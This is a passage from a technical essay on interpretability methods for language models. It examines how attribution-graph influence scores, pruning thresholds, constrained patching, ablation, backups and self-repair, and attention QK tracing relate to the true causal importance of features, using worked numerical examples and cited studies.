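| E (token) | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Q (feature) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R (feature) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X (error) | 0.17 | 2 | 0 |

P ranks first on every measure, tied with E on influence, but the order of the other nodes varies. X ranks second by out-degree and last by influence because its two edges have small weights, which out-degree ignores. E has zero betweenness because no node comes before it, so it can't lie between two others.

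Betweenness also gives Q and R equal scores. Each gets half a point because the routes through them from the error node X to the output are equally short. The path from E through P and Q to L accounts for 45% of the output's explanation but adds nothing to Q's betweenness, because the path from E through P straight to L is one step shorter. Two of P's three points come from routes that end at Q and R, so those points give no direct information about the output.

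In *Centrality and Network Flow*, Borgatti (2005) gave a general explanation for disagreements like these. He argued that every centrality measure, or at least its popular interpretation, assumes a particular kind of flow through the network, and is only appropriate for that kind. He classified flows by their route and by how they spread. The route may be the shortest path, a path that never repeats a node, a trail that never repeats a connection, or an unrestricted walk. Traffic may spread by transfer, like a parcel, which the sender no longer has; by copying from one person to the next, like gossip; or by copying to all neighbours at once, like a broadcast.

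In *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, Newman objected to shortest-path betweenness on the same grounds and proposed a version that includes contributions from essentially all paths. Zweig (2021) adds that real processes often violate the assumptions behind the measures people apply to them.

A signal in a transformer travels along every available connection, so a measure that covers all paths suits an attribution graph better than betweenness, which counts only the shortest ones. Since the graph has no loops, Borgatti's paths, trails and walks are the same here.

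The method of spread is more of a problem. A feature P broadcasts by adding its vector to the residual stream, where features Q and R and the output L can all use it in full. The influence score instead transfers credit in the opposite direction, starting with one unit at L and dividing each node's share among its inputs. This is a sensible way to work out where the output's input came from. Finding out what would happen without P requires following a change forwards through the model, which can give a very different answer.

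### Signs, sizes and thresholds

The clearest difference between a feature's influence score and the effect of ablating it comes from taking absolute values. Suppose a feature F is the only input to two other features, U and V. U adds 2 to the output's logit and V subtracts 2, while an unrelated feature G adds 1. The absolute contributions total 5, so U and V each score 0.4, F scores 0.8 and G scores 0.2. Although F's score is four times G's, ablating F switches off both U and V and leaves the logit at 1, while ablating G lowers it to 0.

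Real cancellation is unlikely to be this exact, but it may be very common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logit of the predicted token into signed contributions from individual neurons and attention channels. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token had a median size of seven times the net total. A single prediction depended on 3,000 to 200,000 components when he measured contributions by absolute size, but only on dozens when he divided by the net total. In his main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction. Eight were enough to produce the same token with every other neuron and attention channel at that position set to zero.

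Oskin found even more cancellation inside the model. About a dozen upstream components supplied 90% of a neuron's input when he counted contributions with their signs, compared with many thousands when he counted them by absolute size. The influence score divides by the absolute total at every node on the way back, so any distortion can build up along a path. However, Oskin studied neurons and attention channels. Far fewer transcoder features are active at once, so they may not cancel to the same extent. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises the same concern about individual weights, since a ranking by absolute attribution can select connections with opposing effects.

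In the example with F and G the net total is 1, so dividing by it would give U a share of 200% and V a share of −200%. Such shares can't be probabilities in a random walk, and they grow without limit as the net approaches zero. Absolute values keep every share between 0 and 1. They also count inhibition, which can be part of a mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, the basketball features had negative edges to "football", and suppressing a wrong answer can help the right one.

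The division also removes information about size, so the score can't be used to compare amounts of input across prompts. Suppose a source supplies half of the input to a logit on each of two prompts, and the inputs total 10 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The source's direct edge gives it an influence of 0.5 on both prompts, though removing it would take away 5 units on the first and 0.05 on the second.

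The influence score also doesn't account for activation thresholds. In the invented numbers for the acronym graph, a "Digital" feature supplied 0.6 of a later feature's pre-activation of 1.3, or 46%. Without that input, the pre-activation would be 0.7. If the later feature's threshold is 0.5, it stays active but loses 46% of its strength. If the threshold is 1, it switches off completely. The influence score is the same in both cases because it depends on the inputs the feature received, not on how close the feature was to switching off.

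### What a high score can mean

Features in different positions can have the same score. P in the six-node graph is a bottleneck because every route from the token to the output passes through it. Without P, Q and R would lose most of their input. A feature can also score well as a broadcaster, through many weak connections. If it supplies 5% of the input to each of thirty features, and each of those has an influence of 0.2, its own influence is 0.3. Ablating it might change very little, since each of the thirty would keep 95% of its input.

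Q is an example of a last step. Its influence comes entirely from its direct edge to the output, and it mostly passes on what it received from P. The "say DAG" features in the acronym graph are in a similar position.

A feature that represents general context can also have a high score. Ameisen and colleagues call such features, like "this is a math problem" on addition prompts, "boring" but necessary, and often leave them out of their simplified diagrams. A feature like this may help the model answer with a number without helping to make that number 95 rather than 98. Its importance depends on whether we want to explain why the model answered with a number or why it answered 95.

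An experiment by Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, suggests that the ranking contains many features of this general kind. They used Gemma-2-2B and prompts of the form "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". For each of the other 49 states, they suppressed features for that state's city, name and capital, amplified the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model's answer changed to Austin. They chose the features in different ways:

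- Their own method runs each feature on a few related prompts and groups features by the concept they respond to. It redirected the answer for 40 of the 49 states.
- Taking the features with the highest influence, without regard to concept, worked for at most 6 states, even with about 100 features at a time.
- Random features, matched for number and layer, never worked.

Selecting features by influence failed even though the amplified features carried 1.09 to 2.93 times as much total influence as those in the concept groups. When Birardi and Paulo tried all 2,450 swaps between pairs of states, the swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time with concept groups, 4.2% with features selected by influence and 0.7% with random features.

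This test favours features that identify a specific state. A feature for capitals in general, or for the grammar of the sentence, could be essential to the original answer and still not help change it from Sacramento to Austin. The result therefore shows that a high score gives little indication of what a feature contributes, at least for one kind of factual question in one small model. High-scoring features may still contribute to the original answer.

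Some of these positions are easy to tell apart in the graph. A last step exerts most of its influence through its direct edge to the output, while a broadcaster supplies a small fraction of the input to each of many targets. Recognising a context feature takes more than one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing related prompts and setting aside the features present in all of them.

### Replacement and completeness

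Ameisen and colleagues use the same matrix to calculate two scores for how much of an output the dictionary explains. One is the replacement score, the share of influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the random walk, this is the chance that the walker ends at a token, which is 0.83 for the six-node graph.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it, completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes with more weight for those with more influence on the output. In the six-node graph the fractions are 1 for L, 0.9 for Q, 0.6 for R and 1 for P. If we give L a weight of 1 and the features their influence scores, the result is

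(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.83 × 1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.83) = 0.94

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. If a path runs through four well-explained features before reaching an error, the path counts as a failure in the replacement score, but each explained step still raises completeness.

The difference is largest when paths are long. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these values for two dictionaries of 10 million features:

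| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries explain almost the same proportion of the input at each step. The per-layer graph probably scores much lower on replacement because its paths have more steps, and each step is another chance to run into an error. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. If we treat completeness as the chance of avoiding an error at each step, we would expect replacement scores of about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. The close match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that path length explains most of the gap.

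Both scores describe the graph as a whole and don't measure whether a particular edge is right. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests individual edges separately, by intervening. Both scores also use the absolute values in A, so two large contributions that cancel each other still count as explained input.

### Pruning the graph

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones that together make up about 80% of the total. They then recompute the fractions for the smaller graph and score each edge by multiplying its fraction by the influence of its target, or by the target's probability if the target is an output. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total edge score. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a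 factor of about 500.

The 80% refers to the sum of all the influence scores, which counts a walk once for every node it visits. In the six-node graph, P, E and Q have 2.16 of the total of 2.63, or 82%, so we could drop R and X. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they measure a pruned graph, so a walk that reaches R now ends there. The share of the output that can be traced back to the prompt, which is the replacement score, therefore falls from 0.83 to 0.65, even though we kept 82% of the summed influence.

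For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", they give the size of the graph at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. No threshold is obviously the right one, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice as arbitrary. They set the thresholds by hand to get graphs that were small enough to read and still contained the important paths.

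The number of nodes that survive pruning depends on how evenly influence is spread. *DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in an image generator, applied the same 80% threshold to features that process the image and features that process the text prompt. The graphs for text features were smaller than those for image features before pruning but larger afterward. Most of the influence among image features was concentrated in a few of them, so a small set was enough to reach 80%. Influence was spread more evenly among text features, so more of them were kept. A larger pruned graph therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more complicated mechanism.

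Pruning thresholds also differ between studies. The package page for the library by Hanna and colleagues lists defaults of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, but an example in their paper uses 0.95 for edges, and Birardi and Paulo used 0.85. Pruning removes edges, so anyone comparing a feature's degree (its number of connections) in two published graphs needs to check the thresholds first.

On long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can use the score while building the graph, before there is a full one to prune. They start at the output, estimate which nodes have the most influence, and compute incoming edges only for those, treating every unexplored node as an error. They update the estimates as the graph grows and stop at a set number of nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced at most the 7,500 most influential features, on the grounds that the rest were unlikely to matter. If the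 score underrates a feature at this stage, that feature's inputs never enter the graph.

Keeping more influence also doesn't guarantee a better account of what the features do. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's automatic method put 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. An existing hand-annotated graph used 21 features in five groups, with scores of 0.70 and 0.30. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the hand-picked groups in the swapping experiment, the answer changed to Austin for 38 of the 49 states, only two fewer than with the automatic groups.

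## Whether influential features matter when removed

The influence score comes entirely from the graph, so only an experiment on the original model can show whether high-scoring features matter to its output. Ameisen and colleagues ran such an experiment on their 18-layer research model. On each of 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and compared the model's predictions with those of an undisturbed run. They measured the difference as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions p and q over the next token, it is

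KL = Σ p(token) · log(p(token) / q(token))

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whether the ablation raises or lowers the model's confidence in its answer. The influence score is also unsigned, so it is reasonable to compare the two measures.

The researchers then compared how well a feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence predicted the effect of ablating it. Influence was the best predictor, followed by the direct edge and then activation. This makes sense for features like those on "Digital" in the acronym graph, because they act largely through later features and a direct edge omits those indirect effects.

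The measure of success was the correlation between the logarithms of influence and effect, averaged over the prompts. It shows whether features with ten or a hundred times more influence tend to have correspondingly larger effects, but not how large an effect to expect from a given influence, such as 0.4. Most features in an unpruned graph have very little influence, so a score could do well on this test by separating them from the rest, even if it ranked the top twenty features, which are the ones researchers read about, badly.

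In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence matrix's score for each pair of features with the effect of ablation. They ablated each source feature and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman correlation between the score and the size of the change, averaged over 20 prompts, was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs combined high influence with no effect, or low influence with a large effect.

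### What constrained patching can confirm

How much these results prove depends on how the researchers removed the features. They used the procedure from the acronym experiments, which they call constrained patching. It fixes the MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance.

Suppose an experimenter ablates a feature in layer 1 and patches layers 1 to 5. Features in layer 3 receive a different input, so their activations change. In an ordinary run, the change would spread through the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5. Here the patch has already fixed those outputs, so the change cannot spread that way, and the model can only start to respond in layer 6.

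The choice of range is therefore a compromise. A short range leaves out what the feature contributes to later layers, but a long one leaves few layers free to respond, and a range that covers the whole model tests nothing about how the model responds. For example, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected that extending the patch would increase the effect up to a plateau before layer 13 and then shrink it, because a longer patch would stop those later features from passing the change on.

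They also describe an alternative, iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond to one another. This includes the knock-on effects, but errors build up from repeatedly encoding and decoding the features. Testing one particular connection is also harder.

As with the acronym, constrained patching is almost certain to confirm direct edges, because it reuses their vectors and attention scores. If the patch ends at the target's layer, the result has to match. Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token X. Inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, so the test is whether C and X fall too.

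The correlation of 0.72 probably overstates how well the graph predicts knock-on effects. The patches in that experiment covered three layers, starting with the source feature's own, so for a target close enough to the source, the measured change is essentially the direct edge again. The correlation combines these pairs with pairs connected only through other features.

Even when a direct effect is guaranteed, its size may not match the influence score. In the earlier example, a feature receives +3 from one source and −1 from another, with influence fractions of 0.75 and 0.25. If the feature's threshold is zero, ablating the first source switches it off, a change of 100%, while ablating the second raises its activation from 2 to 3, a change of 50%. The influence fractions rank the two sources correctly but misstate the relative sizes of their effects, and a correlation between rankings only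 tests the order.

The experiment on the output gives better evidence for indirect effects. If ablating a feature affected the output only directly, direct edges should have been the best predictor. Influence was a better predictor, which suggests that the indirect paths in the graph correspond to something in the original model.

### Faithfulness from layer to layer

A broader test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. The two models agree perfectly by construction when nothing is changed, so only a change can reveal a difference.

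They disturbed the models at one token position at a time by changing an earlier feature's activation, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or adding a random direction. They consider the first method the most realistic. A random direction may lie where the model has little activity, and an encoder vector points where the replacement model is most sensitive. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones and compared the resulting change in the two models.

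One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, and the normalised mean squared error was about 0.4. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Some simple geometry connects the two figures. If the real change has length 1 and the predicted change has length r, the squared error is

1 + r² − 2 · 0.8 · r

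which is 0.4 when r = 1. The reported averages are therefore what we would get from a prediction of the right size that was about 37 degrees off in direction. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular, that is fairly close.

The agreement gets much worse over the following layers. The direction of the predicted change drifts gradually, but its size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also increases the normalisation divisor, which limits the change. In the local replacement model, the divisor stays constant, so the change can keep growing.

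Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reconstruct the model's activations better. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the features interact as the model's own components do. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction. Their error was lower one layer later, but it accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones.

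These results are hard to reconcile with the many interventions that seemed to confirm the graphs, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the explanation must be that the interventions were a less demanding test. The experimenters usually changed a whole group of features together, chose the layer range with the largest effect, and checked only whether other groups went up or down. A graph can pass that test even if it misrepresents how much a single feature matters ten layers later. Influence adds up paths of every length, so it depends more on distant effects for early features than for later ones, and the predicted effects of early features have the most layers in which to go wrong.

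### Backups, self-repair and negative activations

A feature can have high influence and still be dispensable, most simply because other features have the same effect. Suppose four features each add 2 to the right answer's logit, giving it a lead of 8 over the only alternative. The model gives the right answer a probability of 99.97%. If we ablate one feature, the lead falls to 6 and the probability only to 99.75%. If we ablate all four, the probability falls to 50%. Each feature supplied a quarter of the lead, but ablating them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters much.

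A model can also compensate when an experimenter removes a component, which researchers call self-repair. Ameisen and colleagues note that this could happen if components that were inactive on the original run become active after an ablation and dampen its effect. For example, a feature might promote an answer while suppressing a second feature that would also promote it. Ablating the first would allow the second to become active. The graph would not show this possibility, because it includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers could search for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

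Normalisation could have a similar effect without any backup feature. Suppose a feature adds 1 to a logit and everything else adds 4. Ablating the feature shrinks the residual stream at that point from a length of 10 to 8. Because the model now divides by 8 instead of 10, the remaining contributions grow from 4 to 5. The logit therefore stays at 5, whereas a graph with a frozen divisor would predict 4.

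Constrained patching prevents some kinds of self-repair. Later attention heads can't shift to other positions to recover the missing information, because their attention scores are frozen, and MLPs inside the patched range can't adjust their outputs in response. Ablation might therefore matter less in a model without these constraints. But it might also matter more, because freezing attention prevents any damage that the ablation would otherwise do to attention patterns. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

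Backups also help explain why Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative multiples of the original activation, rather than zero, to change a prediction. In the example with four features, an experimenter who had found only one of them would need to give it an activation of −3 times the original to cancel the other three. More generally, if the features that an experimenter controls supply a fraction f of an effect, the multiplier M that cancels the whole effect is

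M = 1 − 1/f

If the features supply half the effect, a multiplier of −1 is enough to cancel it. The −4 that Hanna and colleagues used on the Texas features would be consistent with those features supplying a fifth of the effect, and the −5 used on "say _A" would be consistent with a sixth.

This assumes that the missing part acts in the same direction and that the effects add up, so these fractions are only illustrations. We also can't infer a hidden mechanism from a large multiplier, because such an extreme change may disrupt parts of the model that the feature doesn't normally affect. If a multiplier of −5 changes the answer and ablation does not, the feature may be one of six equal contributors, or it may contribute almost nothing.

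### Parallel mechanisms and the test of necessity

Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a test when several mechanisms work in parallel, so they don't treat a weak ablation effect as a refutation.

The argument is sound for backups. If either of a bridge's two cables can carry the load, an engineer explaining what holds it up should mention both. However, mechanisms that work in parallel are not always backups, and some of the researchers' own examples show large effects from removing just one. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" and a much smaller effect on the other group, so the answer depended on both paths even though they were separate.

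The clearest example is 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path computes the last digit and another estimates the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. The researchers warn against taking such patterns too literally, because inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Inhibiting the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" spread the answers over a range of about five. The size path kept the answer roughly right but could not determine the last digit.

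These experiments suggest a way to check whether the argument about necessity explains a particular failed ablation. If a central feature seems dispensable only because it has a backup, removing both should have a large effect. If removing all the features with the same apparent role still has no effect, parallel mechanisms are no longer a good explanation.

### Learning which features to keep

Testing every combination of features in this way is impossible, because n features have 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a billion for 30 features. *Matryoshka attribution*, whose method ranked the weights in the toy model of interference, instead learns a ranking by removing many components at once. It starts from pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "The key" and "The keys" for subject–verb agreement. To remove a component on the first prompt, the method replaces its activation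 with its activation on the second.

Every component has a score S, which starts at zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number k of components to keep and converts the scores into a mask:

α = σ(S + c)

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is a constant chosen to make the values of α sum to k. Each component's activation becomes α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its value on the other prompt. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model still ranks the first prompt's answer higher. The same scores have to work for every k, so each larger set of components contains the smaller ones, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls.

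This can reveal a feature that has a backup. Removing the feature alone may have no effect, but on many training steps the backup will be largely absent too, so the feature's contribution becomes visible.

The paper compared the method with gradient-based ones, which estimate the effect of replacing an activation without actually replacing it. The simplest multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient, which is how sharply the output responds to a small change in the activation. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps between the two prompts. After one training step, the method's learned scores match, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients, so any advantage comes from further training.

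One comparison used sparse autoencoder features for the MLP outputs of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as arithmetic and subject–verb agreement, and gave the reconstruction error its own score. Matryoshka attribution scored highest on the benchmark's main measure, both for these features and for every other type of component tested. That measure is the scaled logit difference between the two possible answers, averaged over sets of retained components ranging from 0.1% to 100%. The scaling gives the full model 1 and a model with every component replaced 0.

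A high score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean that the retained components behave like the full model. If every set matched the full model exactly, the average would be about 1. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, a version of the method that ranks connections between components scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Many of its sets must therefore favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, probably because they leave out components that oppose that answer. Oskin's results showed that such opposing contributions can be very large.

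*Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges that the logit difference has no upper limit and that large sets dominate the average. It therefore adds a second measure, compactness, which is how often the retained components still give the right answer the higher logit, with more weight on small sets. On compactness, the method either beat Integrated Gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component. Training it to concentrate on small sets put it ahead of Integrated Gradients but somewhat worsened its result on the first measure.

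The benchmark didn't include logit influence, so we can't conclude that a learned ranking would beat it. The closest method tested was the simplest gradient method, since an edge in an attribution graph is also an activation multiplied by a derivative. The learned scores also describe a task, averaged over many pairs of prompts, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt.

The choice of replacement also changes which features appear important. A feature that is equally active on both prompts, such as one for "this is a math problem", keeps the same activation when swapped, so it appears unimportant even though setting it to zero could ruin the answer. Replacing activations with those from another prompt therefore identifies the features that distinguish one answer from another, while zero ablation also picks up the general context features that often have high influence. Ameisen and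 colleagues cite a finding by Miller and colleagues that measures of a circuit's quality are very sensitive to apparently minor choices about ablation.

### Six components or 160

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter standard. They argue that a component is unimportant on an input only if we can remove it along with any combination of other unimportant components, wholly or partly, without changing the output. They applied this standard to a small four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their components are rank-one matrices rather than dictionary features. Each reads one direction and writes another, and the components of each weight matrix add up to approximately the original matrix. About 10,000 components were in use across the model, and on average 205 mattered at each token position.

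A second network assigns each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each token position. An experimenter then multiplies the piece by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays. If g = 0, the mask can have any value, so the piece may stay, disappear or be present in part. Training tries to keep the importances low while ensuring that the model's output barely changes, whatever the values of r. It can't try them all, so it uses random values and also adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

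To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues optimised the importances again for one prompt and one output token. They did this once with random and adversarial masks, and once using the importances themselves as masks, which sets r to 0 and simply removes everything unimportant. The numbers of pieces they had to keep were very different:

| Prompt | Next token | Model's probability | Pieces kept, rest removed together | Pieces kept, adversarial masks |
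|---|---|---|---|---|
| The princess lost | her | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| The prince lost | his | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| < u , v | > | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

Of the six pieces for the princess, four carry information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, from 0.586 in the full model. When an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to leave in, the probability drops below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are enough to produce "her" but do not suppress the model's other pathways, which would predict different words. A test that removes all of those pathways together hides the need to suppress them.

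An invented example with four parts shows how the method of removal can change the count. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rival is

lead = max(a, b) + c − d

with a = b = 2 and c = d = 1, so that the lead is 2. Parts a and b are backups for each other, and c and d cancel out. If we want a set of parts that preserves this lead, the result depends on the test:

| Test | Parts that count as important |
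|---|---|
| Remove one part at a time | c and d |
| Remove all the others together | a (or b) |
| Remove the others in any combination | a (or b), c and d |

Removing a alone changes nothing because b takes over, so the first test misses both backups. Keeping only a gives the correct lead of 2, so the second test misses c and d. The third test finds c and d because removing either one alone changes the lead, but it still requires only one of the two backups. If we looked for the parts that produce the largest lead, we would keep a and c and drop d, for a lead of 3. The same thing probably happens when a small set of components outperforms the full model.

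When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant outputs of layer 1's attention from the full model at the last position of the bracket prompt, the probability of a closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same outputs from the adversarially pruned graph. The probability stayed at about 1 when they also removed everything outside the graph, but fell to 0.021 when they instead applied adversarial masks to everything outside it. An experimenter who tested the graph only with everything else removed would conclude that layer 1's attention was irrelevant.

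The prompt can also be used to check whether one component backs up another. Two MLP pieces, in layers 2 and 3, contribute most directly to the closing bracket. Removing the layer 3 piece lowers the bracket's probability to 0.158, removing the layer 2 piece lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.18, and the joint loss is 3.22, so neither piece seems to compensate for the other's removal.

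A large loss from removing a piece isn't enough to tell us what the piece does. In layer 3's attention, removing all the relevant output pieces except one lowered the probability only to 0.498, while removing the remaining one almost destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece mainly sets the typical size of later activations, rather than doing anything specific to brackets.

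The figure of 160 is not the true number of important parts either. The optimisation balances accuracy against a penalty on the number of pieces. This penalty was about eleven times heavier for the princess's small graph than for her large one, and twenty times heavier for the prince's, which may explain some of the difference in size. The bracket comparison is fairer because its penalties differed only by a factor of two, and its graphs still had 14 and 158 pieces. The large graphs are also incomplete. Under adversarial masks, the princess's 150 pieces give "her" a probability of 0.443, compared with 0.586 in the full model.

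A stronger adversary would probably require more pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of the whole model by letting the adversary search for longer. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. They don't think complete resistance would be desirable, because an adversary with enough freedom can exploit interference among parts that the model hardly uses. They have no firm rule for how much resistance to require, but suggest that a decomposition should withstand the combinations of removals that researchers are likely to perform.

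## Important features that score low

Ameisen and colleagues could remove only active features in their ablation experiments, and they kept attention frozen. The attribution graph has the same two restrictions. The influence score and the ablation can therefore both miss a feature that matters because it directs attention or because another feature keeps it switched off, and the correlation between them is not evidence about such cases. Other important features score low because of how the dictionary divides up the model's activity.

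### What attention moves and where it looks

Researchers split the work of an attention head into two parts. The OV (output–value) circuit determines what the head copies, and the QK (query–key) circuit determines where it looks. A head at a query position q looks back at key positions k. Leaving out a scaling constant, it computes:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

attention(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q, j))

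output(q) = Σ_k attention(q, k) · W_OV · x_k

Here x is the residual stream at each position, and W_QK and W_OV are fixed matrices. The second line turns the scores into fractions that add up to 1. An attribution graph breaks down the third line into contributions from features but treats the attention fractions as fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of what an attribution graph leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I ..." with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" have edges to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why it chose that word over "visiting" or "sad".

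Small transformers solve this kind of prompt by induction, which takes two attention heads. Olah describes these heads in terms of features in a July 2025 collection of notes from Anthropic. At the word "Sally", a previous-token head copies information from "Aunt" and writes it as a new feature, "the previous token was Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because that position has this feature, and converts the "Sally" feature into "say Sally". Only this conversion belongs to the induction head's OV circuit, so only the conversion appears in the graph as an explanation of the output. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier methods could explain the whole mechanism, so their graph is arguably a step backwards here.

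Suppose, with invented numbers, that the induction head can attend to "Sally" or to two other words, all with an attention score of 0. The feature "the previous token was Aunt" raises the score for "Sally" to 4, which gives "Sally" 96% of the attention. If full attention to "Sally" would add 6 to its logit, the head adds 5.8. Without the feature, each word gets a third of the attention, and the head adds only 2. The feature is therefore responsible for 3.8 of the 5.8, but the graph attributes the whole amount to whatever the head copied. If the head copies nothing from this feature, the feature's influence through the head is zero in the graph.

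Constrained patching would not correct the mistake, because it also holds attention at 96%. An experimenter has to let the attention change to find the effect.

The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question, where nobody knew the mechanism in advance. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph traces this answer to the letter itself and to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

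Ameisen and colleagues guessed that the end of the prompt attends to whichever option has an active "correct answer" feature, but they could not rule out other explanations. For example, the model might tag each letter and its date with a shared marker, then use the marker to attend directly to the letter "B".

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a way to test such guesses. An attention score is a product of two residual streams, so we can write each as a sum of features and multiply out:

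score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i(q) · a_j(k) · (d_iᵀ · W_QK · d_j) + bias and error terms

Each term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes all 3, so there is no natural way to divide the credit between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore rank whole pairs by the size of their terms, which they call QK attribution. With 200 active features at each position, the list has 40,000 pairs for every head.

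The researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge, which is difficult with transcoders because an edge can span many layers. If each layer has 16 heads, a signal can go through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, so it has 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and no signal passes through a chain of heads. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may describe only the exact prompt under study.

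On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found that the heads that copy "Sally" combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. They turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the most relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. These features therefore affect the answer through QK circuits, which the original graph leaves out.

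The intervention needed roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when one stops attending to "Sally", a form of the self-repair that constrained patching suppresses. When attention was frozen in all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

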